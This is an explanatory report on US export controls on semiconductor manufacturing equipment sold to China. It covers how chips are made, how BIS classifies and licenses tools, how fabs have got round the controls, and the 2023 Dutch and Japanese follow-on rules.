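# US export controls on chipmaking equipment and their repeated delays

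## How chips are made and how an export control works

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions and a separate set on the finished chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The machines matter because a country that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to make them. BIS has extended the rules several times, often late. Some extensions appeared long after officials had begun drafting them, one was suspended within weeks, and others applied to American companies well before the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar rules for theirs.

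The official term for these machines is "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", or SME. A chip factory, or fab, holds hundreds of them, and most come from a few suppliers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

### One wafer's path through a fab

A chip starts as a small patch of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The fab builds the chip up from the surface one patterned layer at a time, with transistors (electronic switches) at the bottom and the wiring that connects them above. Li (2023) describes the sequence in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's lithography machines.

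The first step is deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the whole wafer. The main makers of these machines are Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. A coating tool then spreads a light-sensitive liquid, photoresist, over the film, and the wafer moves into the lithography machine. Light picks up a pattern from a mask, and the optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy beside the first, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. ASML's one established rival in the more advanced lithography machines is Nikon of Japan.

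In the more common "positive" type of resist, the areas struck by light become soluble, and a developer washes them away. Reactive gases or chemical baths then etch the film wherever resist no longer protects it, transferring the pattern into the film. Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials also compete in etching equipment. On some layers, another machine then fires charged atoms into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts. Finally, the leftover resist is removed.

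The fab has to check its work between steps because it can't repair a layer once it is buried. Inspection machines detect defects, some only about 20 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They also measure overlay, which is how precisely each layer lines up with the one beneath. The American company KLA leads the market for these machines.

Then the cycle starts again. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to four months. Li puts the number of steps in the thousands, evidently by counting more finely. Machines that run day and night at this precision drift out of calibration and wear out. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines and swap parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article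 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Selling equipment therefore leads to years of servicing, which a government can restrict as well as the sale.

At the end, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies, and packaging mounts each die on a base that carries its connections. AI processors can multiply numbers faster than ordinary memory can supply them, so manufacturers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor in the same package. HBM is a stack of memory dies with thousands of tiny vertical connections running through them. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* reported that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has five active stacks. Nvidia lists the chip's memory as 80 gigabytes, with a speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. Memory dies and processors are made on different production lines with different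 processes, so a country can master one and still be unable to produce finished AI chips because it lacks the other.

### EUV, immersion DUV and multiple patterning

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. BIS uses a standard formula for this in its list of controlled goods, which the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette, prints with a constant of 0.25:

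smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With air between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture stays below 1, and at a typical 0.93 the formula gives 52 nanometres. Immersion DUV lithography fills the gap with a film of water, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even an aperture of 0.33 gives about 10 nanometres. These limits are theoretical, and features in real production are somewhat larger, but the three methods rank in the same order.

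Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of the lenses found in a DUV machine. Only ASML makes EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025), and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Immersion DUV machines are harder to regulate. Fabs use them to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and even fabs that own EUV machines use DUV for less demanding layers. With enough effort, a fab can also use immersion machines for some layers that would otherwise require EUV.

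This technique is called multiple patterning. In its simplest form, the designer splits a dense pattern between two masks, each with its lines twice as far apart. The fab prints and etches one set of lines, then prints and etches the other in the gaps. The alignment between the two sets, called overlay, must be precise, because a second set that lands a few nanometres to one side spoils the spacing.

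Self-aligned patterning avoids part of this problem. The fab prints a set of widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines, leaving two finer lines in place of each one. Repeating the coating and removal turns those two into four, so a single lithography step produces lines about four times as fine. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* lists this technique as self-aligned quadruple patterning.

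These lines run unbroken across the chip, but a circuit needs breaks in them, and making the breaks takes more masks. *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, from the Belgian research institute imec, compares the options for the tightest wiring of a 5-nanometre chip. (Names like "5-nanometre" label generations of technology, and nothing on the chip need measure 5 nanometres.) With immersion lithography, the lines need quadruple patterning and the breaks need three more rounds of lithography and etching. That makes four exposures, where EUV might print the layer in one. Chipmakers have nonetheless used multiple patterning to get down to the 7-nanometre generation, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning EUV Vs. High-NA EUV* describes.

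Making a layer with multiple exposures takes longer and lowers yield. A layer that needs four exposures occupies lithography machines for roughly four times as long as a layer that needs one, so the fab needs more of these machines, and more etching and deposition machines, to produce the same number of wafers.

Yield is the share of the dies on a wafer that work. If a wafer holds 60 large AI processors and 45 pass their tests, the yield is 75 percent. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow* warned that splitting a layer over several masks can reduce yield. Suppose, for illustration, that each exposure and its associated steps have a 0.5 percent chance of ruining any given die. A chip with 40 layers and one exposure per layer survives with probability 0.995^40, or 82 percent, which leaves about 49 good dies out of 60. If 20 of those layers need four exposures each, the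 chip needs 100 exposures in total and survives with probability 0.995^100, or 61 percent. The fab then gets about 36 good dies, a quarter fewer, from a wafer that cost more to process.

The air in a fab is about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside, according to ASML, but an occasional speck still gets through and can ruin a die. Losing a larger die wastes more of the wafer, and AI processors are among the largest dies made. What a given stock of machines can produce therefore depends a good deal on yields at Chinese fabs, which outsiders can only estimate.

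### Classifying machines and chips

US export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Part 734* applies the regulations to all items in the United States, all US-origin items anywhere in the world, and certain foreign-made goods. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

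BIS classifies items on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. In the code 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production equipment. Codes for related software begin with 3D, and codes for technical know-how begin with 3E. Goods that fall under the regulations but aren't on the list are labeled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a license.

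The entries for machines are defined by physical measurements. According to the Federal Register, 3B001 covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. It also covers machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less, by the formula above, and have an overlay error of no more than 1.50 nanometres. The 45-nanometre limit separates immersion DUV machines from dry ones, and the overlay limit narrows the entry to the immersion machines best suited to multiple patterning. A machine with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres falls under a different entry, 3B993. If it was built abroad, US jurisdiction over it depends much more on who is buying it and what the buyer's fab produces.

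For finished chips there is a simpler yardstick, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. By industry convention, a multiplication and its accompanying addition count as two operations.

NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. BIS counts only the rate without the shortcut, which is half that, about 989 trillion. *Peak FLOPS*, an online reference note, calculates the same rate from the chip's 528 matrix units, each performing 1,024 operations per clock tick at 1.83 billion ticks a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800.

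At 8 bits the H100 performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its score is the same. At 64 bits its 67 trillion operations would score only about 4,300, but BIS uses a chip's highest score at any length. The main threshold is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A further test divides TPP by die area to catch smaller chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers instead.

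### Licences, buyers and foreign-made machines

When a product requires an export licence, a company can still apply to sell it, and BIS and other agencies review the application under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they start from the facts of the particular sale. The policy also affects how many companies apply, because they are more likely to do so when they have some chance of success. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved certain AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

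Many equipment controls depend on the destination and cover exports to Macau and to a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Others depend on the recipient. The Entity List names organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A seller may need a licence to send goods to a listed company even if an unlisted company in the same country could buy them without one.

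An end-use control depends on what the equipment will be used for, whether or not the buyer is on a list. A deposition machine may need no licence if it goes to a fab that makes chips for washing machines, but need one if the seller knows that the fab makes chips at an advanced node. For logic chips, which perform calculations, "advanced" means the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or any design whose transistors stand up from the silicon surface. Memory chips have separate limits. The control's weak point is that it depends on what the seller knows. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but a fab does not always tell its suppliers what it makes. Companies asked BIS to name the advanced fabs publicly, and BIS responded in part by adding more of them to the Entity List.

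The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a particular company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that certain sales now need a licence, effective immediately. Under many of the end-use and end-user controls, BIS requires even a shipment already in transit to stop until the company has a licence. Separately, American citizens and companies may not help to supply certain advanced equipment to China, even when the regulations do not cover the equipment itself.

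But ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron build their machines abroad, so a control confined to American goods would not cover them. Under an older test, a foreign-made product comes under the EAR for most destinations if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how the product was made. The version for chipmaking equipment applies only if the machine falls under specified entries of the control list and the seller knows that it is bound for China or another embargoed destination. The machine must also be a direct product of specified US technology or software, come from a plant that is itself such a product, or contain a component from such a plant.

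The clause on components gives the rule most of its reach. Every modern chipmaking machine contains chips, and nearly every chip comes from a fab that uses American equipment. A note in the regulations confirms that one such chip is enough to bring a machine under the rule. Read literally, this gives the United States a claim over almost every advanced chipmaking machine in the world. How hard to press that claim against allied companies is a diplomatic question, and BIS has written exclusions into the licence requirements.

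### From draft to binding rule

BIS can act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from steps that US agencies ordinarily have to follow: publishing a proposed rule, inviting public comment and waiting before the final rule takes effect. For its largest chip controls, BIS has used interim final rules, which take effect before it collects comments.

Such a rule can have several dates. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Companies had until 31 December to comply with the equipment provisions and until 31 January 2025 to comment. In the same document, BIS acknowledged that it was still reviewing comments on its October 2023 rules. The comment period therefore lets companies respond to a rule without delaying it.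 When a control arrives late, the time has usually gone into drafting, arguments between agencies, lobbying and talks with allied governments before publication, rather than into formal procedure.

"Delay" can mean three things in this history. Late publication means the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not yet issued a rule. For example, BIS made no substantive update to its equipment controls after December 2024, which ChinaTalk contrasts with the yearly revisions before then. Postponement or suspension means a published rule is not in effect. In November 2025, BIS stayed its ownership provisions for a year but left their text in the regulations. An allied gap is the time between an American control and its Dutch or Japanese counterpart, during which ASML or Tokyo Electron can keep selling or servicing equipment that their American competitors cannot.

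## October 2022: the first rules, and why machines are harder to control than chips

The first broad US rule on chipmaking equipment left companies almost no time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) on 7 October, and the equipment provisions took effect that day, six days before the Federal Register printed the text. Limits on what American citizens and companies could do followed on 12 October, and limits on AI chips on 21 October. As its one concession on timing, BIS let goods already on their way on 7 October go ahead without a licence if the export was complete before 7 November.

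Earlier measures had targeted individual companies or a single type of machine. Chris McGuire, who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, described three from the first Trump administration in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), a statement to a House subcommittee. In 2018 the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, on the Entity List. In 2019 American officials persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, and in 2020 Commerce listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. McGuire traced the wider approach to a September 2022 speech in which the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. That goal required controls on advanced chipmaking by any Chinese company.

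### Listed tools, advanced fabs and American workers

The rule restricted equipment in three ways. First, BIS named specific machines. It added an entry, 3B090, to the Commerce Control List that defined eleven kinds of deposition equipment, most of which lay down metals such as cobalt and tungsten. The metal contacts in an advanced chip are so narrow that a small cavity can spoil one, and several of the definitions concern this problem. One covers machines that can fill an opening without leaving a cavity, even if it is under 40 nanometres wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide. A seller needed a licence to send any of the listed machines, or parts specially designed for them, to any buyer in China. BIS would presume denial unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States or a partner country.

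None of the eleven definitions covered lithography. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Written Presentation Public Briefing Advanced Computing Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Rule* (2022) described the listed tools as essential for high-end production and made only in the United States. The bureau planned to propose the same definitions in 2023 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. Because the bureau chose tools with no foreign maker, no Dutch or Japanese company could undercut the ban, but the new list also left out the machines Chinese fabs depended on most.

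The second control depended on what the buyer's fab made. It applied to fabs in China that produced any of the following:

- logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or with transistors that stand up from the silicon surface;
- NAND flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers of memory cells;
- DRAM, the working memory from which manufacturers build HBM, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less (half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next).

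A seller who knew a fab made such chips needed a licence for every item under US jurisdiction, from an etching machine to a replacement valve. A seller who knew an item was going to a Chinese fab, but not what the fab made, still needed a licence for any chipmaking equipment, materials, software or know-how on the control list. If the seller knew the fab made only older chips, the October rule restricted little beyond the eleven kinds of deposition tool. BIS also required a licence for any item that would help a company in China develop or produce its own chipmaking equipment.

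The provision for sellers who did not know what chips a fab made kept them from using ignorance to avoid the rules, but a fab could still keep buying equipment if it convinced its suppliers that it made only older chips. BIS recommended that sellers get a written statement of how the customer would use the equipment and also consider any other information they could find.

The third control applied to American citizens and companies, who needed a licence to ship equipment to an advanced Chinese fab, to help someone else ship it or to service it there, even if the equipment was outside US jurisdiction. An American engineer at a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker therefore needed a licence to repair its machines at such a fab, but a Dutch or Japanese colleague did not. BIS exempted administrative and clerical work such as arranging a shipment, according to *Just the Facts*, a guide by the law firm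 ArentFox Schiff to the agency's answers to exporters. McGuire testified that American toolmakers responded by halting all maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs, on site and online.

Because fabs in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for chips from the start, and a chip from a foreign fab needed a licence for China much as an American one did. BIS wrote no such rule for equipment until December 2024. Until then, a machine built abroad usually fell outside the end-use control unless it exceeded the 25 percent limit on American parts. This gap applied to Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, whose governments had yet to adopt comparable rules, and to the overseas plants of American toolmakers.

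*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an etching chamber, needed for the newest type of transistor, that Lam Research could not ship from its American factories to China. Lam could legally sell the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia, even to a company on the Entity List, as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

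### A number for chips and a judgement for machines

BIS used two measurements to define which AI chips it controlled. The October 2022 entry covered a chip if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. An exporter can work out both from the highest figures the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and the classification does not depend on who the buyer is. Designers can make chips that fall just short of a threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20 for the Chinese market, but BIS can respond by changing the threshold.

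Machines can seldom be measured so cleanly. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, the industry analyst Doug O'Laughlin gave the example of a metal deposition tool that a fab uses for widely spaced features but can also use for finer ones. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls such tools "node-agnostic". Immersion DUV machines are the most important of them. If BIS sets a technical limit loose enough to spare makers of car chips, it also lets through machines that an advanced fab can use, while a strict limit cuts off both kinds of chipmaker. BIS tried to avoid that choice with the end-use control, which was based on the fab rather than the machine.

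The thresholds for fabs are also open to interpretation. The 18-nanometre limit for DRAM depends on how half-pitch is calculated, and BIS changed the method in 2023. Patel and colleagues report that the 2022 control covered CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, but that the new method excluded it even though its process had not changed. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19.

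The variety of equipment adds to officials' work. A fab needs machines for lithography, etching, deposition, implanting atoms, cleaning and measurement, and the properties that make a machine suitable for advanced production differ by type. By late 2025, the United States restricted more than three dozen tools throughout China, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Officials have to define each one separately, keep up with new models and predict which older models a resourceful fab could use for advanced production. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this burden to spare ordinary commerce, and its December 2024 rule said that calibrated controls tend by nature to be more complex than broad ones.

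The suppliers also answer to three governments. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron together sell 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. A US ban alone works best where the Dutch and Japanese companies sell no substitute. But Lam and Tokyo Electron both make the tools that etch at very low temperatures, which the most advanced NAND requires, and no other company does. Patel and colleagues argue that a ban on Lam alone would give Tokyo Electron the Chinese market and leave Chinese fabs no worse off.

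Something like this may have happened on a larger scale. McGuire testified that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not freely supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. Part of the increase may have occurred because BIS added existing customers to the Entity List, but the pattern is still what one would expect if foreign suppliers were replacing American ones.

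### Neighbouring fabs

The end-use control applies to a fabrication "facility". Exporters soon asked what that meant, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was the building where production at the restricted level takes place. ArentFox Schiff read this to mean that a supplier might be free to sell to one building but need a licence for the next, and that a building with both advanced and older production lines counted as restricted. BIS later widened the term to include research fabs and sites for late-stage engineering or early manufacturing, as Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) explains.

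Separate buildings can work as one fab. Patel and colleagues described two SMIC fabs connected by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. BIS had listed the fab that made advanced logic chips. SMIC claimed the other fab ran only older processes, and that fab could import tools useful for both older and advanced processes. Wafers from the advanced line could therefore reach the imported machines without anyone moving the machines.

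The same study found listed and unlisted fabs side by side in other places. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted company in a network of fabs that Patel and colleagues attribute to Huawei, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed producer of advanced logic. A buyer can also have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later send it to any fab.

This evidence, from company records and satellite photographs, is circumstantial. It shows that Chinese fabs had the means and a strong motive to share tools, but not that any particular machine moved from one building to another. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that Lam may have moved some sales in 2023 and 2024 from restricted companies to newer ones that stood in for them, but it did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

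New companies can be set up faster than BIS can add them to the Entity List. SwaySure, PST and SiEn, three chipmakers with ties to Huawei, were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, but BIS did not list them until December 2024. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China* reported that John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, welcomed new listings at that time but objected that BIS was still restricting individual fabs instead of whole companies. His letter cited the wafer bridge.

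Some of the leakage occurred simply because BIS approved the sales. It listed SMIC in 2020 with a permissive licensing policy and afterwards granted licences to supply it. Douglas Fuller, writing in China Leadership Monitor, attributes SMIC's ability to make the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro smartphone directly to loose licensing. If Fuller is right, the chip is better evidence of officials' willingness to approve sales than of the difficulty of controlling machines. Both explanations can be true, however, because stricter licensing would have slowed SMIC's listed fabs without affecting an unlisted fab next door, which needed no licence for most tools.

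### Inspections in China and the case for a country-wide ban

An end-use control depends on the government's ability to find out how a buyer uses a machine. In February 2026, eight House members from both parties wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick about the limits of inspections in China. According to their letter, which appears in the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (2026), American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities before each visit, may wait weeks or months for it, and are escorted by Chinese security personnel. The wait would give a fab ample time to hide violations. BIS also has few people to send. Witnesses at a November 2025 House hearing warned of staff shortages at the agency, according to Medill on the Hill's *House Committee Warns Export Control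 Loopholes Are Accelerating China's Chipmaking* (2025).

The signatories wanted controls that would not depend on such visits. They asked the administration to press allies for country-wide restrictions on "chokepoint" equipment and subcomponents, meaning everything China cannot produce itself. They proposed clear deadlines but did not name a date. If allies missed the deadlines, they wanted the United States to be ready to act alone, for example by forbidding the use of American components in chokepoint tools bound for China. They also asked for country-wide limits on servicing "to the extent feasible" and a briefing within a month. Several of these ideas reappear in the MATCH Act, a bill to write equipment controls into law. A related text before the House Rules Committee (2026) also calls for country-wide controls on key chokepoint equipment.

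BIS already uses both approaches. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes equipment that the United States restricts throughout China from equipment that it restricts by end use and end user. Under a country-wide ban, an exporter needs to know only what the machine is and where it is going, not whether the fab has a listed owner, what it makes or who works nearby. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many tools should move from end-use and end-user restrictions to a country-wide ban.

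McGuire would move nearly all of them. Advanced fabs use only 300-millimetre wafers, so he recommends restricting every tool that can process wafers of that size. Such a rule would be easy to apply and hard to evade. It would also affect much ordinary production, because many fabs use 300-millimetre wafers to make 90-nanometre chips, a generation that dates from 2004. McGuire sees this as a benefit because he also wants to slow China's growth in older chips, but anyone who wants to restrict only AI and military chips will see it as a drawback.

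Toolmakers would lose a large market. China bought $38 billion of equipment and services from the five big companies in 2024, or 39 percent of their combined revenue. The House Select Committee on the CCP answers that demand for chips would remain and that other countries would build the fabs instead. It quotes Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of ASML, who expected a temporary disruption and little change in the outlook for 2030. Wennink was describing demand across the whole industry, so his remark is less reassuring for a company whose products sell especially well in China.

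A wider ban could also push Chinese fabs towards Chinese machines sooner. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced production, although their makers would struggle to supply enough of them. The committee replies that Beijing has made domestic equipment a priority since at least 2015 and that its toolmakers may already have as much money as they can absorb. That argument is persuasive about state funding but less so about customers, because Chinese fabs have little reason to buy inferior domestic machines while they can still buy from Tokyo Electron. A ban would give them a reason to switch.

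### Parts and maintenance

A customer can replace, copy or improve the parts of a chipmaking machine, whereas a chip is finished when it leaves the factory. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. ASML depends on a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, for its lenses and mirrors and has told investors that it could not stay in business without them. Chinese toolmakers have no equivalent supplier of optics, but they have a choice of suppliers for many other parts. Among the foreign parts that help China build its own machines, the February 2026 letter singles out electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place by static charge.

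BIS has restricted American parts for most of China's toolmakers, but many tools can use components from competing vendors, and the two largest suppliers are the United States and Japan. Allied governments had not restricted sales to these toolmakers when McGuire testified in November 2025. To control machines fully, governments would have to control the supply chain down to pumps, power supplies and gas valves, many of which are also used outside chipmaking.

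Parts also make technical limits harder to enforce, because buyers can use them to upgrade a machine after it ships. The members of Congress cited a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies were upgrading imported lithography machines to a level that probably exceeded the export thresholds. A machine can therefore end up over the limit even if the seller described it accurately when it shipped. A buyer can't raise a chip's TPP in this way, because matrix units can't be added to a finished chip.

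Governments can still limit a machine's usefulness after it is sold by cutting off maintenance. Analysts disagree about how much this would achieve. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. Patel and colleagues estimate that a full cut-off of American and allied equipment and service would severely handicap existing fabs, or even make them inoperable, within six months.

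ChinaTalk expects that losing access to parts would hurt Chinese chipmakers more than losing the toolmakers' engineers. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, often through Chinese subcontractors, and these engineers would still be there if the companies left. The lasers that serve as light sources in DUV machines are harder to replace when they wear out. They usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to supply replacements, as might unauthorised vendors working from leaked designs.

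Under the 2022 rule, American companies stopped servicing China's advanced fabs, but the fabs kept running and expanded their output. This shows that the fabs could survive without American service. Dutch and Japanese engineers stayed, though, so it doesn't show what would happen if all three countries withdrew. In particular, the lithography machines, for which China has the weakest substitutes, never lost their maker's support.

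### The cost of a late rule

The same delay can therefore matter much more for machines than for chips. Suppose a seller ships 10,000 AI chips a month to China, and a rule against these sales comes six months late. The delay lets through 60,000 chips, and the number stops growing on the day the rule takes effect. Now suppose a rule on machines comes six months late, and in those months a Chinese fab buys equipment that lets it make an extra 10,000 AI chips a month. If the equipment works for five years, it produces 600,000 chips, nearly all of them after the rule takes effect.

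The real ratio could be much smaller. Another lithography machine adds no output if the fab is short of etching tools, and finished processors are of little use without HBM. The fab may use the machine for phone chips, and a chip made four years from now will be further behind the best of its time than a chip bought today. But the basic asymmetry remains, because a machine keeps adding chips for as long as the fab can keep it running.

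Buyers' expectations also matter more for machines than for chips. Buyers who see a rule coming can stock up, and stockpiled machines stay useful far longer than stockpiled chips, which newer designs soon overtake. Public debate about a future control therefore gives Chinese fabs a reason and an opportunity to buy early, as they did while the Dutch and Japanese governments were preparing their rules.

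A late rule on machines lets through more than a late rule on chips, but governments can recover some of the loss by withholding parts and engineers after delivery, provided that every government with an important supplier agrees to do so. Once chips are delivered, officials have almost nothing left to withhold. The February 2026 letter calls each chokepoint tool that enters China a "permanent loss" of American leverage, which is an overstatement given that its signatories also propose restricting servicing.

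### What makes machines easier to control

In other respects, machines are easier to control than chips, because they are huge and there are few of them. An EUV machine travels in three Boeing 747s, whereas an AI chip fits in hand luggage. BIS expected the October 2022 rule to produce about 1,600 additional licence applications a year for chips and related computing products, but only about 80 for equipment (50 for the listed tools, 25 under the end-use control and 5 under the limits on Americans). BIS would presume denial in most cases of either kind, so the gap is probably due to there being many more sales of chips than of machines.

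A small market is also easier to trace. The House Select Committee on the CCP reconstructed much of China's equipment buying by asking five companies for their sales records, and eight Chinese firms were among the top 30 customers of every one of the five. No such short list exists for AI chips, which reach users through server makers, distributors and cloud companies. The committee also recommends that toolmakers sell only to the final user and fit their machines with location tracking. For lithography machines at least, the maker's engineers visit so often that they are likely to notice if one has moved, though it is less certain that they would report it, since the customer pays their employer.

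Smuggling is a more serious problem with chips than with machines. In *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China uses sophisticated networks to obtain restricted AI chips, in addition to the large volumes it buys legally. In 2024 Patel and colleagues noted that several cloud companies and marketplaces in China offered restricted H100s. Chinese developers can also rent chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet, which leaves customs officers no shipment to stop.

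A fab cannot rent a lithography machine over the internet. The nearest equivalent is to order chips from a foreign fab under someone else's name. Huawei has done this too, according to Patel and colleagues, obtaining thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, through a Chinese design firm called Sophgo. They consider this a major failure of enforcement but say it supplied few chips compared with Huawei's domestic production, which depends on imported machines.

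Machines are also harder to replace. McGuire cites estimates that Chinese toolmakers had 14 percent of their home market in 2023 and that a fab with only Chinese equipment probably could not make chips more advanced than the 90-nanometre generation. These figures seem to conflict with ChinaTalk's more recent view of Chinese etching and deposition tools, but both could be right if lithography is what holds back an all-Chinese fab. China had not produced a commercially viable DUV immersion machine by October 2025.

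Nearly all of these advantages apply at the border. Governments can see a lithography machine leaving the Netherlands far more easily than a box of processors leaving Malaysia. Once the machine is inside China, they have to rely on the customer's statements and escorted inspections. A country-wide ban takes full advantage of how visible machines are at the border, but it also stops sales to ordinary chipmakers. The fab-by-fab approach allows those sales but requires BIS to judge how buyers use their equipment, which is the hardest part for it to observe.

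| | AI chips | Chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of control | Performance figures for the chip | Technical limits for listed tools; for the rest, the fab and what it makes |
| What the seller must find out | The chip's specifications and destination | Also the buyer's products, building by building |
| Foreign-made goods | Under US rules from October 2022 | Mostly outside the 2022 rule; later US rule exempts key allies |
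| After delivery | Works without the maker | Needs parts and servicing for years |
| Main ways round the rules | Smuggling and remote rental | Unlisted companies, shared tools, foreign parts |
| Effect of a late rule | Lets through the chips sold in the meantime | Lets through machines that make chips for years |
| Ease of tracing | Low: small, numerous, many resellers | High at the border, low inside China |

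## 2023 to mid-2024: waiting for the Netherlands and Japan while Chinese fabs bought machines

The October 2022 rule left ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron free to sell China most of what they built at home, so American officials tried to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls. On 27 January 2023, after talks in Washington, both governments agreed to stop some shipments of their most advanced equipment. They did not announce the agreement publicly, but Swanson (2023) reported it in the *New York Times* article *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*, citing people familiar with it. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because the parties had not yet worked out some details.

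The next day ASML (2023) said that governments still had to settle the measures and write them into law, which would take time, and that its business would continue meanwhile. Both predictions were correct. CSIS, more confident about what the agreement would achieve, wrote that the American policy could have backfired disastrously if Dutch and Japanese companies had filled the gap that American suppliers left in China, but that this would not happen. McGuire's later figures on ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales in China suggest that they did fill much of that gap.

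### From agreement to enforcement

Japan finished its rules before the Netherlands did. Its trade ministry published a draft on 31 March 2023 and took comments until 29 April (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2023). The ministry issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's translation, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They require a licence to export 23 types of equipment to any destination. The rules do not single out China, but exports to 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, follow a simpler procedure, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*.

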